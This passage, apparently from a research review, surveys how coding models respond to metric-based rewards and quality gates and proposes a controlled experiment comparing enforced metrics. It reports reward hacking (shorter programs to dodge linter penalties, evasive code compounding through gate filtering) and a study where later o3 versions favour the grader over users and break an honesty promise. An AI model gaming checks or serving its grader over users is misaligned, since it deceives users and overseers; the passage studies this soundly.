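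Models can also game a metric in less extreme ways than writing an empty program. Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models of about one billion parameters or fewer. When the reward consisted only of penalties from the linter Ruff, training could push the models toward shorter programs that had fewer violations but were not reliably more correct. This is another form of the size confound. A reward that also included tests reduced the problem and raised the share of solved tasks by up to 13 points.

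Rewarding code quality in training can also improve it as judged by a measure not used in training. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) added a quality score, built from many analyzers, to training that rewards working code. Expert human annotators judged the resulting code to be better.

Kadam's comparison is less encouraging, because the techniques used to train the Gemma models clearly beat best-of-n only on the issue counts that the analyzers compute.

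### When an analyzer beats the tests

An analyzer reward can improve correctness more than a reward for passing tests. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared five rewards on two diffusion models, which write a program by repeatedly refining a whole draft instead of adding one word after another. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks, where a task counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed.

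| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Output contains code | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Code parses | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similar to a reference solution | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

DiffuCoder scored 13 points higher on HumanEval when trained with the Pylint reward than with the test reward. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the model failed nearly all the hard training tasks, so the test reward was almost always zero and the model learned little from it. The Pylint reward gives partial credit to programs that fail the tests.

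But a reward for producing any code at all came within 2 points of the Pylint reward on that benchmark. So the Pylint reward's advantage over the test reward seems to come mostly from avoiding an uninformative reward rather than from what Pylint measures. For Dream-Coder, the two rewards gave similar results. The models did not collapse into empty output, perhaps partly because Pylint scored only programs containing code that parsed.

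The study measured correctness and length but not maintainability. It shows that an analyzer can be a useful training signal for a model that fails most of its tasks, but a strong coding agent that already passes most tests is in a different situation.

### A gate can become a training filter

A company can also train a model on code that has passed a gate, without any explicit reward. This may happen unintentionally if agents' code enters public repositories and a later model learns from those repositories. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, model the process as a filter. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the gate accepts it. The accepted code then has the distribution

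q(c) = p(c) · r(c) / Z,

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If the next model copies this distribution exactly and the process repeats, the probability of c after t rounds is proportional to p(c) · r(c)^t. Small differences in acceptance therefore compound.

Suppose 10% of a model's programs evade a metric and always pass the gate, while the other 90% pass 80% of the time. The share of evasive programs grows to about 25% after five rounds of selection and 51% after ten. If the gate rejects evasive programs more often than the others, their share shrinks. If it passes both kinds at the same rate, the share stays the same.

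Song and colleagues repeatedly trained small code models on the models' own programs, using 5,000 per round. Every version ended up worse than it started, whichever filter they used. Fixed checks, such as whether a program compiles and meets static quality rules, kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. When the model judged its own programs, its approval of them rose while their correctness fell. Real training also includes human code and usually stronger filters, so the decline should be slower or absent.

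Another model could look for evasions before the code enters the training data, but it would miss some. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) includes manipulating complexity and coverage among its categories of cheating. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 63% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, though newer models may do better.

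### Learning to side with the grader

Training a model against a metric may teach it a general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, whatever the user wants. When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model with this habit writes the same code as one that tries to serve the user, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how a model behaves, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

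Both copies then wrote code. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the result is

gap = R(grader prefers them, users don't) − R(users prefer them, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model's output favors the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers specified preferences for both the grader and the users because a model told only the grader's preference might act as if users shared it.

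The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They used 14 coding evaluations and three arbitrary style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option made the code better. Later versions sided more with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership, though the trend varied between evaluations. Their preferences among parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

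The effect extended beyond style. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward what the grader rewards from 33 to 86 percentage points.

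A quality gate resembles a grader because it scores the code and determines whether the agent has succeeded. An agent with this habit might put the gate's score ahead of what the user asked for, increasingly so as training continues. Højmark and colleagues did not test quality gates, and the versions of o3 they studied lacked the safety training that released models normally receive.

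## How to compare one metric with another in a controlled experiment

No study appears to have compared several enforced metrics, but studies of single metrics and one experiment on spending limits already contain most of the methods needed to do so. The design proposed below combines these methods.

### Separating the gate from the metric

Besides setting a target, a gate adds text to the agent's context, interrupts its work and makes it try again. Any of these could change the code, whatever the metric is. The experiment therefore needs a control group that gets the same added text, interruptions and retries, but without a useful metric.

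*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control to study token limits. An open model repaired 136 short Python functions, with four runs per function in each group. In some groups, a run ended once it reached a fixed number of tokens. Depending on the group, the prompt stated this limit, added nothing, or added an unrelated sentence of similar length saying that the task was part of a batch of evaluations.

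| Limit enforced | Extra sentence in the prompt | Runs that repaired the function |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | States the limit | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | Unrelated | 60.7% |
| Yes | States the limit | 57.9% |

Enforcing the limit lowered the success rate by 20 points. With the limit enforced, the rate was 4.4 points higher when the prompt included a sentence telling the agent about the limit than when it had no added sentence, and 7.2 points higher when the added sentence was unrelated. The information about the limit therefore added nothing and may have done slight harm. Without the unrelated sentence as a control, the researchers would probably have concluded that agents work better when they know their limit. They tried only one such sentence, and its mention of evaluations may have affected the model, so a study of quality gates should use several.

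*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) matched the form of the feedback more closely. Small models tried to repair their own failed programs in 290 combinations of task and model. One group saw the failed code with facts from running it, and another saw the same code with generic advice in the same layout, with the same number of bullet points. The facts led to a net 15 more repairs, although the difference reversed in a small additional sample.

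### The proposed groups

The proposal uses five metrics, and each has a report arm and a block arm. The fifth metric is deliberately irrelevant to quality.

| Metric | What the message lists | Withheld check |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | Changed functions above the limit | Total branches in the program |
| Test coverage | Changed lines that no test runs | Share of the researchers' own faults that the tests catch |
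| Mutation score | Faults that the tests missed | Share of the tests that pass on a correct program |
| Analyzer issues | Rule violations in changed code | Findings of a different analyzer, and new suppressions |
| Irrelevant metric | Changed functions with an odd number of lines | All of the above |

Each metric has two arms. Both get the same list, but an agent in the block arm cannot finish until the list is empty or its budget runs out. The difference between the two arms' results is the effect of not letting the agent finish. All five metrics share one arm with no messages and one reminder arm, which makes 12 arms in total.

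An agent can satisfy the irrelevant metric by adding a blank line to a function. If the program still improves on the withheld checks, the interruption or the extra attempt probably caused the improvement. The irrelevant metric is easier to satisfy than a complexity limit, so the agent would face fewer refusals. Researchers should therefore report the number of refusals in every arm.

If the reminder includes no target, like the one Chapados and colleagues used, the experiment can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the measurements. But if it does include a target, each metric needs its own reminder arm.

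The limits also have to be about equally strict, or the experiment will compare strictness instead of metrics. Researchers could run the reminder arm on a separate set of tasks and set each limit so that about half of the programs miss it. Such a trial can also expose a bad rule. Nabi and colleagues' first formula set the spending limit so low that the model could not begin 7 of 11 trial tasks, and they replaced the formula before the main experiment.

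Every arm gets the same maximum number of tokens per task, including tokens used on refused attempts. Arms may still use different amounts. In Kadam's comparison, techniques that revised code often stopped early and used about 60% of their calls on average. Researchers should therefore report how many tokens each arm used and add a best-of-n arm, which uses its full allowance on independent attempts.

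A time limit would be less fair than a token limit because some metrics are slow to compute. Chapados and colleagues reran the agent's tests to measure coverage, which added less than 1% to the model's working time on Commit0 but 33 to 44% on SlopCodeBench. Mutation testing usually takes even longer because it runs tests against many faulty versions of the program. Researchers can report this computing time separately.

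### What to measure

Researchers score each program on its enforced metric, the withheld checks and held-out correctness tests. They should also record whether the requested feature still exists, since an agent can clear a violation by deleting the feature. The metrics can also serve as withheld measures for one another. For example, code from the coverage arms gets a complexity score that the agent never saw.

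Follow-on tasks matter most because they measure maintainability directly. An agent in a fresh session makes several changes to each program, with no reports or gates. As in the studies by Pan and colleagues and Patel and colleagues, the agent, the tasks and the hidden tests stay the same, and only the starting code differs. Chapados and colleagues call for a similar benchmark, with long series of change requests for programs that no model has seen.

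Patel and colleagues warn that their framework, CodeThread, may leave an unrepresentative sample because it discards agent code that fails existing tests or already solves the follow-on task. In an experiment with several gates, discarding code could also leave a different sample in each arm, so researchers have to use every program in the follow-on tasks.

Token use on follow-on work is hard to compare fairly. Pan and colleagues compared it only on the 325 of 1,996 tasks that the agent fully solved from both versions of the starting code, because failed runs stop at different times. This leaves out the tasks where the starting code determined whether the agent succeeded. Nabi and colleagues divided all tokens by the number of solved tasks. By that measure, their spending limit made the agent about twelve times as efficient, although the agent also solved far fewer tasks. A study should report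 both measures alongside the success rate.

The comparison also needs an estimate of how much results differ by chance. Pan and colleagues' design provided one because both conditions started the first task from identical code. Success rates on that task still differed by 1.8 points (95% interval 0.0 to 3.7). Running the follow-on tasks twice on the reminder arm's code would provide the same kind of estimate.

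### Real improvement, empty gain or harm

The main comparison is between each useful metric and the irrelevant one, both enforced by a block.

| Enforced metric | Withheld structure and test checks | Held-out tests and features | Follow-on tasks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | No worse | More solved, or same success at lower cost | Real improvement |
| Better | Better | No worse | No difference | Better code by other measures, but no benefit for these later tasks |
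| Better | No difference | No worse | No difference | Empty gain |
| Better | Any result | Worse | Any result | Harm to the current program |
| Better | Any result | No worse | Fewer solved, or same success at higher cost | Harm to later work |
| No difference | Any result | Any result | Any result | The gate did not change what it enforced |

"No worse" means that the interval rules out a loss larger than a limit the researchers set in advance. "No difference" means that the interval rules out a meaningful change in either direction. If the interval is too wide for either conclusion, the result is unresolved and doesn't count as an empty gain.

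Suppose a coverage gate raises coverage from 60% to 95%, but the agent's tests catch no more of the researchers' set of faults, and later agents do equally well with or without the gate. The coverage gain is then empty. If the new tests also require buggy behavior, as in the example of the 20-kilogram parcel, later agents may restore those bugs to make the tests pass, and the gate then harms later work.

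Researchers would rank the metrics by comparing follow-on results, because the metrics have no common scale. Weighing 20 points of coverage against a drop of 0.2 in the erosion index makes little sense. It is also informative to compare blocks with reports. If a block improves the metric more than a report does but changes nothing else, the refusals have only added to the improvement that brings no other benefit.

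### Runs that never pass

Some agents in the block arms will use up their budget without meeting the limit. If researchers drop these runs, they compare every task in the report arm with only the easier tasks in the block arms. The gate can then look successful even if it leads to fewer working changes.

The usual solution is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in their original groups whether or not they used the tool (*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). Here, that means keeping every run in its assigned arm, even if it failed the gate.

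Researchers must then choose how to score a run that never passed the gate. They can grade the code the agent left, which measures how the gate affected the agent's work, or count the run as a failure, because the team received no change it could merge. The two scores can differ noticeably. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) grades the unfinished work of agents that run out of time, and 11.8% of it passes. The proposed study should report both scores, since the gap between them shows how much working code the gate refused.

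Structural measures need more care, since an unfinished program may look simple only because parts of it are missing. The share of unfinished runs should therefore be a separate outcome. For the follow-on tasks, an unfinished run would leave the project unchanged, because the next developer would find it in that state. Pan and colleagues did the same when an agent produced no valid change.

Some runs may leave nothing to grade. If this happens in 10% of runs and 80% of the others succeed, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. That range is wider than many of the effects the experiment is meant to detect.

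The scoring of missing runs substantially affected the results of the Chapados study, even though its reports were only advisory. On SlopCodeBench, scoring missing runs as zero more than doubled the estimated loss of correctness from the combined reports. When they were given another unfavorable score, the estimated loss was 2.3 points, and its interval also excluded zero. A gate could leave more runs without a result and make how they are scored matter even more.

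Technical failures, such as a server outage, need a separate rule. *Benchmarks as Software* excludes these failures, about 27% of all trials, from its analysis of agent failures. In their study of code review, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues decided in advance to keep sessions that hit a limit on the agent's behavior and always retry those that failed because of a server error.

Retrying only the interrupted runs can still bias the results. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that agents take longer on games they find difficult, so an outage is more likely to interrupt those runs. Retrying them gives the agent a second chance at the runs that were going badly. When a computer restarted during one set of 25 games, the researchers discarded the whole set and began again. Runs in a block arm will often be longer than in other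 arms, so after an outage there, the experimenter should rerun that task in every arm.

### Safeguards that changed the results

Chapados and colleagues list the safeguards they used and what each one changed. The table compares some of their results with and without them.

| Safeguard | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder arm | Complexity reports seem to lower Haiku's erosion on SlopCodeBench by about 0.43 | They lower it by 0.045, and the reminder accounts for the rest |
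| Inlining audit | The whole drop in erosion on Commit0 looks like simpler code | 3 to 46% of the drop remains |
| Separate results for each model | An average drop in erosion of 0.246 on SlopCodeBench | Drops from 0.045 to 0.692 |
| Clustering by project | 7 of 8 estimates on SWE-EVO exclude zero | 4 of 8 exclude zero |
| Missing runs scored as zero | −1.7 points of correctness | −4.0 points |

The researchers also had to block the agents' access to the hidden tests and finished code, because a held-out measure is useless once the agents can see it.

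Clustering matters because tasks from the same project provide partly the same evidence. The 35 tasks in the SWE-EVO experiment came from only six projects, and one project supplied 21 of them. If agents can easily simplify that project's code, this one quirk can affect all 21 results. Treating the tasks as independent therefore made the intervals too narrow. Complexity reports lowered GLM's erosion by an estimated 0.011, but the interval that accounts for clustering ran from a drop of 0.031 to a rise of 0.008. A new study should spread its tasks over many projects, as Pan and colleagues did.

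Repeated runs of one task are not independent, so Wynter used a permutation test that treats the pull request, not the run, as the unit. This keeps five runs on one easy pull request from counting as five separate successes. Such a test swaps the two workflows' labels within pull requests and calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance.

Researchers also need to separate planned analyses from those they thought of later. After seeing the first results, Chapados and colleagues added two runs per task to the reminder arm and the combined arm, and they labeled every figure that used the extra runs. Before looking at any results from the coverage arms, they also decided to exclude six tasks on which the coverage tool did not work.

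With 12 or more arms and several outcomes, some differences will look significant by chance. Kadam made 1,272 comparisons with best-of-n, of which 536 were significant before a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, and 494 after it. A new study could avoid much of this problem by naming a few main comparisons in advance, such as the four between a useful metric and the irrelevant one.

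### How many tasks the experiment needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for experiments that compare two conditions on the same tasks:

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / δ)²

N is the number of tasks, and δ is the smallest change the researchers want to detect. The standard deviation σ measures how much the difference between the two conditions varies from task to task. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

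The Chapados study provides a realistic σ. For DeepSeek on Commit0, correctness was 4.4 points higher with the combined reports, with a 95% interval of about ±5.6 points from 25 libraries. For 25 paired tasks, that interval extends 2.06 standard errors to each side, so the standard error is 5.6 / 2.06, or about 2.7 points. Multiplying by √25 gives a σ of about 13.6 points.

Detecting a change of 3 points then requires (2.8 × 13.6 / 3)², or about 160 tasks. A change of 5 points requires about 58 tasks, and a change of 1 point requires about 1,450. With 25 tasks, the smallest change the experiment would detect 80% of the time is 7.6 points.

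These figures depend heavily on the model and the benchmark. For the other three models on Commit0, the same calculation gives about 200 to 340 tasks for a 3-point change. On SlopCodeBench, it gives about 70 for GLM and about 730 for Haiku.

More runs per task can reduce the number of tasks. If each arm runs a task m times, the variance of the difference is roughly

σ² = τ² + 2s² / m,

where τ² is how much the true effect varies between tasks and s² is how much identical runs vary. Additional runs reduce only the second part. When Chapados and colleagues went from three runs to five on Commit0, σ² fell by 44 to 56%, depending on the model. Even if all the variation came from the runs, the formula would predict a drop of only 40%, so chance probably contributed. Still, the result suggests that most of the variation on this benchmark came from differences between runs. For DeepSeek, the required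 number of tasks fell from about 160 to 85.

Extra runs of the same task may add little information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of agents editing R programs, used 13 runs per task. Depending on the model and the outcome, those runs provided as much information as about five independent observations, or barely more than one. Researchers therefore need a small trial to decide whether to add more runs or more tasks.

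Standard calculators can also give too low a number of tasks. Kotawala considers two systems that succeed on 65% and 60% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. Comparing them requires 1,028 tasks. A user who takes the per-group output of some common calculators and adjusts it for the correlation gets 515, because that figure includes the variation of only one system. This example requires far more tasks than the 58 above because each task is scored as a single pass or fail. Chapados and colleagues used the share of tests passed, averaged over several runs, which varies less.

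The full proposal would need about 9,000 runs per model, not counting follow-on tasks. Correcting for four main comparisons raises the number of tasks from 160 to about 230, and each task would be run three times in each of 13 arms, including the best-of-n arm. By comparison, the Chapados study launched 4,700 runs in total across four models. A smaller first experiment could test only complexity, coverage and the irrelevant metric, each with a report arm and a block arm, plus a reminder arm. It would need about 195 tasks and 4,100 runs per model.

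Existing benchmarks may not have enough suitable tasks. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found that they needed more than the 465 pull requests that met their selection rules, so they registered a different criterion, that the results for all three models should point in the same direction. This standard is weaker because, if there were no effect and the models' results were independent, all three would still point in the predicted direction one time in eight.

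### "No detectable effect" and a tolerable loss

A small experiment can easily miss real harm, so a null result rules out very little. In the DeepSeek example with 25 tasks, a true loss of 3 points would be statistically significant only about one time in five. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that its comparison of 60 tasks had only a 7.9% chance of detecting a method that improved 5% of them. Detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks.

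Even an exact tie can leave a lot of uncertainty. In İşcan's experiment, feedback with code and facts produced 26 repairs, and so did fresh attempts without feedback. İşcan declines to call the two methods equivalent because the sample is also compatible with a real difference.

Researchers can get a more useful answer by deciding in advance how large a loss they would tolerate. They then check whether the whole interval lies above that loss, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. Suppose the tolerable loss is 3 points of correctness. The combined reports on Commit0 gave an interval of −1.2 to +10.0 for DeepSeek and −10.2 to +5.6 for Haiku. Both include zero, so both count as "no detectable effect". But the DeepSeek result rules out a loss of more than 3 points, while the Haiku result is compatible with a loss of 10. (Chapados and colleagues set no such limit, so this only illustrates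 the method.)

A large study can rule out even small losses. Pan and colleagues looked at cases where agents built on agent-written code that had passed all earlier tests, and where the next task was not already solved. They measured a gain of 2.7 points with an interval of −0.5 to +6.1, which excludes a loss of more than half a point.

Failing the test is not evidence of harm. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reran 15 tasks in six variants and allowed a loss of up to 0.10 in the agent's average score. Four variants failed only because their intervals were too wide. Two variants of the same configuration gave opposite results, −0.133 and +0.133.

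Ruling out a loss takes about as many tasks as detecting one. With DeepSeek's standard deviation, an experiment needs about 160 tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss if the gate has no effect on correctness. If the gate lowers correctness by 1 point, the experiment needs about 360 tasks, because the true loss is only 2 points below the 3-point limit. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) estimates that its design would need about 1,500 effectively independent pairs to show that a difference is within 5 points. Its 288 pairs, drawn from 144 tasks, are enough only to detect differences of about 8 to 10 points.

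If the margin for tolerable loss is too generous, a meaningful drop in success can be dismissed as too small to matter. Nabi and colleagues used a margin of 10 points. When they tested a stricter spending limit, telling the agent about it lowered the success rate by 4.2 points compared with the unrelated sentence (−8.1 to −0.2). This loss is statistically significant but within their margin. A team that merges thousands of agent-written changes would probably object to losing 4 more out of every 100, so its margin for a quality gate should be much smaller, perhaps 1 or 2 points, unless the gate saves enough later work to make up for the loss.
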